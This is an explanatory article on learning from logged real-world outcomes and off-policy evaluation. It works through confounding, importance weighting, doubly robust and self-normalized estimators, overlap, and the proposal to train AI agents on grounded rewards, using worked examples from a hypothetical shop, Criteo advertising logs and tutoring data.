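# Learning from logged real-world outcomes: confounding, rare results and long delays

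## What does it mean to learn from logged real-world outcomes?

Learning from logged outcomes means using a record of past decisions, and of what followed them, to improve how future decisions are made. Such records include hospital patient files, web shop server logs and insurance claims. Statisticians, epidemiologists, advertising engineers and researchers in reinforcement learning (AI in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward) have worked on the problem, often under different names. It has become pressing for AI because some prominent researchers now want general-purpose agents to learn this way, from what happens in the world after they act.

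### Actions, outcomes and the value of a policy

In an invented example, staff at a software company decide, shortly before each contract runs out, whether to phone the customer. What the staff know about the customer at that moment is the *situation* (technical papers say "context" or "state"). Phoning or not phoning is the *action*. The *outcome* is what then happens in the world, here whether the customer renews or leaves. The *reward* is the number that a training procedure pushes an agent to raise. It could match the outcome, with 1 for a renewal and 0 for a departure. The company could also base the reward on the customer's satisfaction score after the call, but then the agent could receive a high reward even if the customer leaves.

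A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Examples are "phone everyone" and "phone annoyed customers nine times in ten and the others one time in ten". The *logging policy* is the one that produced the recorded actions, which here is the staff's habits, and it may be unwritten. The *target policy* is the new one whose results the company wants to predict or improve.

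The *value* of a policy π, written V(π), is the average outcome that it would produce:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)$$

Here p(x) is the share of customers in situation x, π(a | x) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the average outcome of taking that action in that situation. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) uses the same definition for a streaming service that recommends one item on each visitor's home page, with a reward of 1 if the visitor plays it. Suppose that half of the software company's customers are content and half are annoyed. Without a call, 80% of the content customers and 30% of the annoyed ones renew, and a call adds ten percentage points in both groups. Phoning everyone then has the value ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.65, and phoning nobody has the value 0.55.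 In practice, the company would have to estimate these renewal rates, which are the values of μ, from its log.

### What a log leaves out

For each customer, the log records the result of the action the staff took, but not what would have happened if they had taken the other action. All such records have the same gap. A website records whether a visitor clicked the advertisement it displayed, but not whether they would have clicked a different one (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*). Similarly, a doctor sees how a patient fared on one treatment, but not how they would have fared on the alternatives.

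*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) illustrates this gap with an invented example that lists twenty members of Zeus's family and whether each would die with a heart transplant and without one. Ten would die if everyone had the transplant, and ten would die if no one did, so its average effect is zero. Yet it would kill six people and save six others. No hospital could compile such a list, because each patient either has the transplant or does not. Investigators can sometimes recover the average effect, which is why most methods in this field estimate averages such as V(π) rather than effects on individuals.

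A log can also omit part of an action's result. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler whose sales records omit shoppers who find an empty shelf. A buyer who mistakes the low sales for low demand will then order even less.

In ordinary supervised learning, each training example comes with its right answer, so a photograph labelled "cat" can be used to score any guess. A log entry only shows the result of the action that was taken. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes such data as biased, because the old system's preferred actions fill most of it, and incomplete, because it has no feedback on the actions that weren't taken. It recommends recording the *propensity* in each entry, which is the probability with which the logging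 policy chose the recorded action, so that a later analyst can reweight the old records to evaluate a new policy.

Mathematical proofs and computer programs also differ from logged outcomes in that a proof checker or a unit test (a short program that checks whether a piece of code gives the right result) returns a result at once, and the learner can try again. In his essay *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy lists three conditions for this kind of practice: the learner can start a fresh attempt, it can make a great many attempts, and an automatic process can score each one. Under those conditions the missing alternatives hardly matter, because the learner can simply try them. The company, however, cannot put a departed customer back to the day before the call. *RLVP*, a 2026 paper about agents that call banks and settle billing disputes, likewise treats each call as a real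 and often irreversible event, unlike a simulator step that a program can replay millions of times.

Forecasting lies somewhere in between. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to put probabilities on news events. They avoided the wait by using events that had already resolved and hiding all news published after the forecast date. The model made four forecasts per question, and training scored each against the result and reinforced those that beat the group's average. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score (the average squared gap between the probability and the 0-or-1 result, so lower is better) fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the model was barely better than that before training. The researchers work for a company that offers this kind of training data, but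 the gain is large and the Metaculus questions came from outside their pipeline. The method depends on events, such as elections, turning out the same whatever the model predicts, so that one result can grade any number of forecasts. When an agent's action changes what happens, the result can grade only that action.

### The proposal to train agents on grounded rewards

The best-known argument for training AI on real-world outcomes is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the reinforcement-learning work behind AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go. Sutton is a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

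Silver and Sutton mainly object to the common practice of training language models on the judgement of people who read an answer and decide whether it is good. They call this "prejudgement" because the rater decides before the answer has had any consequences. An expert who scores a health assistant's advice, for example, does not wait to see whether the user sleeps better. An agent rewarded only for what raters recognise as good cannot discover a strategy that raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton would replace the rating with *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the environment itself. Their examples are resting heart rate, sleep and activity for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and measured carbon dioxide levels for a scientific agent that works on global warming. Other candidates include profit, sales, crop yields and energy consumption.

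Silver and Sutton give two further reasons for the proposal. They think that human-written material is nearly exhausted as a source of improvement in mathematics, coding and science, and that a system trained to reason as people do inherits their mistakes. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and people needed experiments to get past such ideas. As a precedent, Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a language a computer can check. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more through its own attempts.

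People can still give feedback and set goals when a system learns from real-world outcomes. A user can report whether a cake tasted good or how bad a headache is. These reports count as grounded because they come after the consequence. If a user asked the system to "improve my fitness", a learned reward function would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into one number, and the system would adjust that combination if the user was later dissatisfied.

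The argument about the ceiling is good, and it does not depend on any particular algorithm. But Silver and Sutton do not explain how an agent would get a usable training signal from these measures, because they offer no method for separating the agent's effect from everything else that changes them. A resting heart rate falls when the user gets over a cold. Carbon dioxide levels depend on everything that people burn, as well as on oceans and forests, so the effect of any one agent's advice on next year's reading would be far too small to detect. The user's feedback would help to choose which signals to count, but not to find out what caused them to change. Their successful precedents, AlphaProof and AlphaZero, also come from settings where a checker or the rules of a game score each attempt and attempts are easy to repeat.

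This shouldn't count too heavily against a short position paper, the preprint of a book chapter. Silver and Sutton name the tools they expect to matter, including better exploration in the real world, estimates of future reward from sequences that have not yet ended, and *world models*, learned models that predict what follows from an action. They leave building these tools to later research. They also concede that the pace of real events limits how fast a system can learn from them, as in drug trials.

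*The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a panel that Silver joined in September 2025. Physicist Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin-Madison said there that reinforcement learning works well where experiments are quick and practically free, but that each trial on a real physical system takes time and money. Silver agreed that it suits areas where mistakes are small and an agent can learn from them to avoid big ones. He has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Huang and Lin, who write for one of its investors.

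### Four difficulties

Four problems make it hard to learn a better policy from logged outcomes. They often occur together, but fixing one may not help with the others.

People had reasons for their past decisions, and the record may omit them. If doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, and the files don't say how sick each patient was, the drug will look more dangerous than it is. Statisticians call the severity of the illness a *confounder*, something that influences both the action people chose and the outcome. The error it causes is a *bias*, which means the estimate is wrong in a particular direction.

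Results can also be rare and noisy. If one visit in a thousand leads to a purchase, a log of 2,000 visits will contain about two purchases, and a single extra purchase raises the estimated rate by half. Estimates scatter around their average because different samples happen to include different people, and this scatter is called *variance*.

Analysts commonly measure the total error of an estimate by its mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. More data affects these two parts very differently. *Chapter 10*, UC Davis course notes on Hernán and Robins's textbook, gives an example in which seven of thirteen treated patients die. The estimated risk is 54%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 81%. The half-width of that interval is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated risk and n is the number of patients, so a hundred times as many patients with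 the same death rate would narrow the interval tenfold, to roughly 51% to 57%. The interval narrows because chance errors run in both directions and cancel as the sample grows.

Collecting more data does not remove bias. If the software company's staff phone 90% of the annoyed customers and 10% of the content ones, without recording who was annoyed, nine in ten of the phoned customers are annoyed. Of the phoned group, 45% renew, compared with 75% of the customers nobody phoned. The company would conclude from the log that a call lowers the renewal rate by 30 points, when it actually raises it by ten. Increasing the number of customers from a thousand to a hundred thousand would narrow the margin of error from about 3 points to 0.3, but the estimate would still be a 30-point loss. The company would only become more certain of a wrong number, because staff would choose whom to phone in the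 same way for each new customer. To do better, it would have to record which customers were annoyed or choose some of the calls at random.

Another difficulty is delay. A tutor who changes a teaching method in September may have to wait until the June exam to find out whether it helped. Until the result arrives, the agent must either act without it or wait, and by then the pupils, the prices or the agent itself may have changed.

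Finally, many actions may come before a single result. If an agent sends forty emails and then wins a contract, someone has to work out how much each email contributed, and some probably hurt. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. It gets harder as the *horizon*, the number of successive decisions between the first action and the outcome, gets longer. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to solve it for language models that receive a reward only at the end of a task.

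The simulated wholesaler combines delay with credit assignment. Restaurants that receive short deliveries cut their orders over the following weeks, and the buyer has to trace the loss to much earlier decisions. Bansal and colleagues had sixteen leading language models each run the business for 90 simulated days at a time, and only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. Nine of the models played 323 runs in which customers reacted this way. In those runs, the models wrote down the link between falling orders and their own short deliveries 69 times, but they extended protection against shortfalls to all six restaurant and catering accounts within three days of that note only 12 times. The second count somewhat understates the models' use of protection, since it leaves out any set up at the very start, and two of the models were covering nearly every order by day 14. The researchers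 could also replay episodes with different orders, which no real wholesaler could do. They took 50 cases in which one of two OpenAI models had written that it should stock more, and replayed them with the orders from its notes. Net value over the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

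## How can old records show what a different policy would have achieved?

A business can use its old records to estimate what a different policy would have earned, without trying it. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. The main tool comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for samples that overrepresent some kinds of people.

Web companies began using old records this way around 2010 because live tests were slow. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the problem at Microsoft's search engine Bing. To test a change to the system that places advertisements, engineers had to build the change completely, show it to a random share of users and wait a couple of months. Bottou and colleagues instead used the existing log to estimate how the system would have performed over the same period with the change in place. Researchers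 at Yahoo published related methods at about the same time, but later work on learning from such logs, including that of Swaminathan and Joachims, builds on the Bing paper.

### An example: who should get a discount?

A hypothetical online shop has 10,000 customers, half returning and half new. A program randomly decides who gets a discount, giving each returning customer an 80% chance and each new customer a 20% chance. The shop then counts the purchases.

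| Customers | Discount | Number | Purchases | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | Yes | 4,000 | 360 | 9% |
| Returning | No | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| New | Yes | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| New | No | 4,000 | 80 | 2% |

Of the 5,000 customers with a discount, 390 (7.8%) bought something, compared with 180 (3.6%) of the 5,000 without one. The discount seems to more than double sales because returning customers, who buy more anyway, received most of the discounts. Customer type is therefore a confounder. Within each type, the discount changes the purchase rate by only one percentage point, lowering it for returning customers and raising it for new ones.

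Bottou and colleagues cite a real case of the same reversal. Among 700 patients with kidney stones, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly chosen the less invasive procedure for small stones, which are easier to treat.

Suppose the shop wants to compare three policies: discount everyone, discount no one, and discount only new customers. For simplicity, assume the rates in the table are the true averages. The policies' values are then 6.0%, 6.0% and 6.5% respectively, and a good estimator should recover those values from the log.

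### Predicting the outcomes that the log lacks

The most obvious approach is to build a model that predicts the outcome of any action in any situation, and then to average its predictions over the actions that the target policy would take. This is the *direct method*:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)$$

Here n is the number of records, x_i is the situation in record i, and μ̂(x, a) is the predicted outcome of action a in situation x. The hat marks an estimate. In the shop example, the last column of the table can serve as the model, and it gives the correct result for discounting everyone, ½ × 9% + ½ × 3% = 6.0%.

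A real shop knows hundreds of things about each customer, so it can't tabulate every combination and has to fit a model, and the model's errors carry over into the estimate. If the shop's model left out whether a customer was new, it would predict 7.8% for anyone with a discount and 3.6% for anyone without, and the direct method would reproduce the misleading raw comparison. Dudík and colleagues point out that analysts usually fit the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be most accurate for actions that policy would seldom take. The shop has 4,000 records of returning customers with a discount and only 1,000 without, but if the target policy discounts only new customers, the estimate for returning customers depends on the 1,000.

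### Weighting the outcomes that the log has

*Inverse propensity weighting* needs no model of outcomes. The analyst keeps the real outcomes and corrects for how often the logging policy chose each action:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

The recorded action is a_i and its outcome is y_i, which is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The logging policy is π₀, so the denominator is the propensity and w_i is the *importance weight*. (The abbreviation IPS stands for inverse propensity score.)

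To estimate the purchase rate if everyone got a discount, the shop uses only the customers who got one, since this policy would never withhold it. Returning customers had an 80% chance of a discount, so each one who got it counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 customers. New customers had a 20% chance, so each one who got it counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The 360 purchases by returning customers become 450 and the 30 by new customers become 150, for a total of 600 purchases per 10,000 customers, or 6.0%. For discounting no one, the same method gives 100/0.2 + 80/0.8 = 600 purchases, again 6.0%. For discounting only new customers, it gives 100/0.2 + 30/0.2 = 650, or 6.5%.

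The method works on average for any log with known propensities, because the propensity cancels out. In situation x, the logging policy takes action a with probability π₀(a | x), and such a record contributes its weight times its average outcome μ(x, a). The expected value of the estimate is therefore

$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mu(x,a)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)=V(\pi)$$

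Statisticians call such an estimator *unbiased*, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. The errors don't average out if the logging policy never takes an action that the target policy would take, because the shop can't divide by a propensity of zero. They also don't average out if the record omits a confounder, a problem the shop's program avoids by drawing actions at random.

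An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single log. Its *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error. For yes-or-no outcomes and a policy that picks one action π(x) for each situation, the standard error follows from

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{\mu(x,\pi(x))}{\pi_0(\pi(x)\mid x)}-V(\pi)^2\right)$$

If everyone gets the discount, the bracket is 0.5 × 0.09/0.8 + 0.5 × 0.03/0.2 − 0.06² = 0.128. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.36 percentage points. If only new customers get it, the bracket is 0.5 × 0.10/0.2 + 0.5 × 0.03/0.2 − 0.065² = 0.321, and the standard error is 0.57 points.

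| Policy | Weighted estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Discount everyone | 6.0% | 0.36 points |
| Discount no one | 6.0% | 0.51 points |
| Discount only new customers | 6.5% | 0.57 points |

The last policy does the opposite of what the program usually did, so its estimate depends on 130 purchases that each count five times. It appears to beat discounting everyone by half a point. The two policies differ only in how they treat returning customers, and the difference between their estimates has a standard error of 0.55 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to +1.6 points. The interval for the gain over discounting no one is about −0.1 to +1.1. Both intervals include zero, so a shop that had only the log could not establish the gain, although it is real in this example because the table's rates are true by assumption.

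### Combining the two

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method's prediction and uses weighting to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)+w_i\bigl(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The second part corrects the model's prediction by adding the gap between the real outcome and the predicted one, multiplied by the importance weight. If the model is right, the gaps average zero and so does the correction, even if the weights are wrong. If the propensities are right, the weighted gaps average out to the model's error, so adding them removes it.

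The shop can check both cases for the policy of discounting everyone. Suppose it has the correct propensities but uses the bad outcome model, which predicts 7.8% for every discounted customer. The returning customers' gaps, weighted by 1.25, add up to +60 purchases, and the new customers' gaps, weighted by five, add up to −240. The correction is −180 purchases in 10,000, or −1.8 points, which lowers the estimate from 7.8% to 6.0%. Now suppose the model is right but the analyst believes every customer had a 50% chance of a discount.

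| Outcome model | Propensities | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Ignores customer type | Right | 7.8% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong (50% for all) | 6.0% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Ignores customer type | Wrong (50% for all) | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

When both parts are wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors, as Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, prove. In the notation above, with π̂₀ for the analyst's estimate of the propensity, it is

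$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\left(1-\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right)\bigl(\hat\mu(x,a)-\mu(x,a)\bigr)$$

In the table's last row, the first bracket is −0.6 for returning customers and +0.6 for new ones, and the model's errors are −1.2 and +4.8 points. The products are 0.72 and 2.88 points, which average 1.8. But if the propensities are only 10% off and the predictions only one point off, the bias is at most a tenth of a point. The proof assumes that the analyst fits the outcome model on separate data, for instance by splitting the log in two.

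Dudík, Langford and Li tested the three estimators on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they kept the result of one randomly chosen label, hid the rest, and used what remained to estimate a classifier's error rate. Because they knew the correct labels, they could measure how far off each estimate was. On an error rate that runs from 0 to 1, the direct method had a bias of between 0.06 and 0.28, while weighting and the doubly robust estimator each had a bias below 0.01. The doubly robust estimator had a lower total error, which includes variance, than plain weighting on seven datasets, tied on one and was slightly worse on one. On the two smallest datasets, of 214 and 336 examples, the direct method had a lower total error than plain weighting despite its bias.

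An outcome model can remove the noise that comes from differences between situations, but not the randomness of the outcomes themselves, according to the variance formula in Dudík and colleagues' longer paper. In the discount example, even a perfect model would only reduce the standard error for discounting new customers from 0.57 to 0.55 points, because it could predict that 10% of returning customers will buy but not which ones. For rare outcomes, then, the doubly robust estimator mainly protects against bias and does little to narrow the interval.

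### Weights that should average one

The same cancellation shows that importance weights average 1 over many logs. In a single log they may not. If the program happened to give a discount to 1,100 new customers instead of 1,000, the weights for discounting everyone would average 1.05. Had every customer bought something, plain weighting would then give a purchase rate of 105%. The *self-normalized* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

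$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Self-normalization keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes, but adds a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet, 2017) shows that it is a compromise between plain weighting and a simple average for each action. The simple average is best when an action's outcome varies little, while plain weighting is close to the best possible when it varies a lot, as purchases do. Self-normalization does not adapt to this variation, since its balance between the two methods depends on the target policy's probabilities.

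### Replaying a randomized log

The estimators so far evaluate a fixed policy, but some programs learn as they run, so each choice depends on the results of earlier ones. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) develops a method for evaluating such programs, using data from Yahoo's front page, where the logging policy had picked news articles uniformly at random. The analyst goes through the log one visit at a time and checks which article the new program would show. If its choice matches the recorded one, the program learns from the recorded click or non-click, and the visit counts towards its score. Otherwise the analyst discards the visit without updating the program.

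Replay keeps only the logged visits where the program chooses the article that was shown. If the logged articles were chosen uniformly at random from K options, each visit is kept with probability 1/K, whatever the program chooses. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample, and Li and colleagues prove that the program sees any given history with the same probability as it would have live. They report that the estimates agreed well with live tests of several programs. For a fixed policy, replay gives the same estimate as the self-normalized estimator, because every kept visit has the same weight.

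Replay needs a lot of data because it uses only the records in which the logged choice matches the new policy's. A program that chooses among twenty articles needs about twenty logged visits for each usable one. If the logging policy was random but not uniform, the analyst must also discard some of the matching records to even out the proportions. To replay "discount everyone", the shop would keep all 1,000 discounted new customers but only a quarter of the 4,000 discounted returning ones. It would get the right answer of 6.0% from these 2,000 records, but with a standard error of 0.53 percentage points instead of 0.36.

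Discarding records also leaves a program less to learn from before conditions change. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that a news article stays up for between a few hours and two days, and that readers click on it less and less. A program that sees only one visit in twenty has a twentieth as many chances as it would live to learn what each kind of reader likes before the news changes. The paper suggests that this is why a simple program that ignored the reader won a public contest judged by replay on Yahoo data.

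### From judging a policy to finding one

Even if a shop can estimate the value of any policy, searching all possible policies for the highest estimate works badly, because the search also favors policies whose estimates luck has raised the most.

In an extreme case, the shop lets the policy depend on the customer's name, and one candidate gives every past buyer whatever the program gave them and every non-buyer the opposite. All purchases in the log then count, each with its weight, for a total of 360/0.8 + 30/0.2 + 100/0.2 + 80/0.8 = 1,200 and an estimated purchase rate of 12%. No policy in this example can do better than 6.5%. Self-normalizing would raise the estimate to 100%, because only buyers have a weight above zero. The problem does show up in the average weight, which is 0.12 instead of 1. A milder version of this happens in any search. If a hundred policies are all worth 6.0% and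 their estimates have independent errors of half a percentage point, the highest estimate will be around 7.25%.

Swaminathan and Joachims dealt with this by scoring each policy on what the log can reasonably guarantee. Their principle, *counterfactual risk minimization*, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. They wrote it in terms of losses to minimize. In terms of outcomes to maximize, it is

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\left\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{n}}\right\},\qquad u_i=y_i\,\min\{M,w_i\}$$

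The first term is the weighted estimate, with each weight capped at a limit M. This *clipping* keeps a few records with tiny propensities from dominating the estimate, but it introduces a bias. If the shop clipped its weights at four, the estimate for discounting only new customers would fall from 6.5% to 5.2%, and its standard error from 0.57 to 0.45 percentage points. The second term is the estimated standard error times a number λ that the analyst chooses.

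The current policy has an estimated value of 5.7%, which is the share of all customers who bought something. The standard error is only 0.23 points. Without clipping, the rule selects discounts for new customers only if λ is below about 2.4, and the current policy if λ is larger. The penalty therefore favours policies close to the logging policy, where the evidence is strongest.

A penalty with a moderate λ would not reject the 12% policy, because that policy's standard error of 0.62 points is hardly more than that of a policy that does not overfit. The method's mathematical guarantee requires a larger penalty as the number of distinct policies in the search grows, and the guarantee becomes worthless for a family of policies that can memorize every customer. Analysts therefore also have to restrict the search, as Swaminathan and Joachims did by using policies that score each action with a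 linear formula.

The scale used to score outcomes also matters. If the shop scored a purchase as 0 and a missed sale as −1, a policy that never chose the logged action would get an estimate of 0, the best possible score, with no variance. Scoring outcomes from 0 to 1 prevents this.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested their algorithm, POEM, on four public datasets in which an item can carry several labels. A weak classifier, trained on 5% of the data, served as the logging policy. For each logged prediction, the learner saw how many labels were wrong, but not which. On the TMC dataset, the logging policy got 3.45 labels wrong per item, weighting without POEM's penalty got 2.81 wrong, and POEM got 2.20 wrong. On another dataset, LYRL, the penalty made little difference (0.918 wrong with it and 0.921 without). A classifier that saw all the correct labels got only 1.19 wrong on TMC and 0.22 on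 LYRL, so on both datasets the penalty closed less than half of the gap between weighting alone and learning from full feedback.

### A test on real advertising data

Those experiments used logs simulated from data with known answers. In 2016 the advertising company Criteo released a real log. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the first public dataset of its kind with accurately recorded propensities. The log covers more than 103 million displays of banner advertisements with one to six product slots. For each banner, Criteo's system scored the candidate products and then drew from them at random in proportion to their scores, so the probability of every banner was known exactly.

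Lefortier and colleagues checked whether the importance weights averaged 1, as they should. For a policy that picks products uniformly at random, the average was 0.98 on banners with one slot but 0.37 on banners with five. Each extra slot multiplies the number of possible banners, and some were so unlikely to be shown under the logging policy that a single display would count as billions. A log rarely contains any of these, so the average usually comes out too low. On the five-slot banners, plain weighting estimated 59 clicks per 10,000 displays for the random policy, while self-normalized weighting estimated 157. About three million recorded displays of these banners were not enough to determine the value of a simple policy.

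They therefore ran the comparison on the 21 million one-slot displays. They trained policies on a third of these displays, tuned the settings on another third, and used the last third to estimate each policy's click rate by weighting. The margins are 99% confidence intervals.

| Policy | Estimated clicks per 10,000 displays |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.7 ± 2.1 |
| Criteo's logging policy | 53.5 ± 0.2 |
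| Learned from an outcome model | 48.4 ± 3.3 |
| Learned by weighting | 54.1 ± 2.5 |
| Learned by the doubly robust method | 57.4 ± 14.0 |
| POEM | 58.0 ± 3.4 |

The policy based on predicted clicks was worse than Criteo's existing policy. Only POEM's interval lies wholly above the logging policy's, and by less than one click per 10,000. The doubly robust policy differed so much from the logging policy in places that the test data could not show whether it was very good or very bad. Lefortier and colleagues did little tuning, and none of the policies went live. The result is fair evidence that using the recorded propensities improves on plain prediction, but weaker evidence that Criteo would have earned more by switching.

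### A recent use: choosing exercises for students

Ten years later, researchers were applying the same estimators to records that nobody had designed for the purpose. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) used logs from tutoring software to learn how difficult a student's next exercise should be. The largest of their four datasets, from the French platform Pix, has 100,000 students and nearly three million answers. The reward was zero for a wrong answer and increased with the exercise's difficulty for a correct one.

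The logs contained no propensities, so Girard and colleagues estimated them by modelling how difficulty had varied with ability at each step. They then trained policies with each estimator and evaluated these policies on the 20% of students they had set aside. By the self-normalized estimate, the best learned policies beat the existing ones by 23.8%, 22.5% and 38.9% on three datasets, and by about 7% on the fourth.

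The fourth dataset also shows how an outcome model can mislead, because a standard model of right and wrong answers fitted it poorly. A policy that was optimal according to that model scored 0.79 by the direct method, against 0.65 for the existing policy. By self-normalized weighting, it scored 0.54, against 0.64 for the existing policy. An analyst who relied on the model alone would have recommended a worse policy.

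The percentages should be read with caution. The reward measures success at hard exercises rather than how much students learn. Girard and colleagues estimated each student's ability from the complete record, including answers that came after the decision, which a live tutor would not have. On the Pix data, plain weighting put the value of the existing policy at 1.78 and self-normalized weighting put it at 2.17, a gap of about 20% before any new policy was learned. No student has yet used the new policies. The researchers also had to leave out the first exercise on Pix because the software gives every student the same one, so the log can't show how a different first exercise would have worked.

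## What can records not tell about actions that were rarely taken?

Estimating a new policy from old records only works if the logging policy sometimes took the actions that the new policy would take. Statisticians call this condition *overlap*, or positivity. Formally, a log has overlap for a target policy π if, in every situation x that occurs and for every action a,

$$\pi(a\mid x)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$$

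The condition fails if the logging policy never took some action that the target policy needs, and then no number of records will help. It can also hold while the propensity is so small that the estimate depends almost entirely on a few records. More data helps in that case, but the amount needed is often impractical. To rule out both problems, many proofs assume *strict overlap*. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) defines this for a choice between two actions as the requirement that every propensity lie between some fixed number η and 1 − η, for example between 10% and 90%.

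### Actions never taken and actions hardly ever taken

Suppose the shop's discount program had never given new customers a discount, but still gave one to 80% of returning customers. If everyone got a discount, the overall purchase rate would be half of 9%, the rate for returning customers, plus half of the unknown rate for new customers. That unknown rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 4.5% to 54.5%. Ten million more records from the same program would not narrow this range.

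Weighting gives a misleadingly exact answer of 4.5%, the bottom of the range, because a missing record adds nothing to the total. This amounts to assuming that no new customer with a discount would buy. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) that the estimate falls short by whatever the target policy would earn from the missing actions, which in the shop is half of 3%, or 1.5 points. When scores run from −1 to 0, the same gap makes a policy look better than it is. In their example, a learner with unlimited data may choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, because the worse policy puts 60% of its probability on actions that the log lacks.

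The problem again shows up in the average importance weight, which in the shop would be 0.5 instead of 1. The shortfall equals the share of the target policy's choices that the logging policy never makes.

Now suppose the program gives a discount to one new customer in a thousand. Among 5,000 new customers, about five receive one, and each of them counts as a thousand customers. There is an 86% chance that none of the five buys anything, in which case the estimate is again 4.5%. If one of them buys, the estimate is 14.5%. The estimator is still unbiased, because its estimates average out to the true 6.0% over many logs, but a single log will almost never give an estimate near 6.0%.

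The *effective sample size* measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the full number of records. In the original shop, with its 80% and 20% propensities, the 10,000 records give an n_eff of 3,200 for evaluating "discount everyone" and 2,000 for "discount only new customers". With the one-in-a-thousand program, n_eff is 20. Ordinary regression also weights people, but implicitly. In one example from *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021), the effective size of the treated group was almost 98% of its real size, but that of the untreated group was only 48%.

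The formula does not use the outcomes, so it is only a rough guide. The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats the spread of the outcomes as unrelated to the weights, and according to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), this can introduce a substantial error. For "discount everyone", the formula gives the equivalent of 3,200 fresh customers, but the real standard error of 0.36 points is what about 4,400 would give. The real error is smaller than the formula implies because the heavily weighted customers are the new ones, who seldom buy, so their results vary less than average.

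### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is *trimming*, which drops the situations without overlap. If new customers never got discounts, the shop could study only returning customers, and would correctly find that a discount lowers their purchase rate from 10% to 9%. But if the shop applied this result to everyone, it would withhold discounts from new customers, the only group they help. Trimming gives the average effect for all customers only if the discount has the same effect on everyone.

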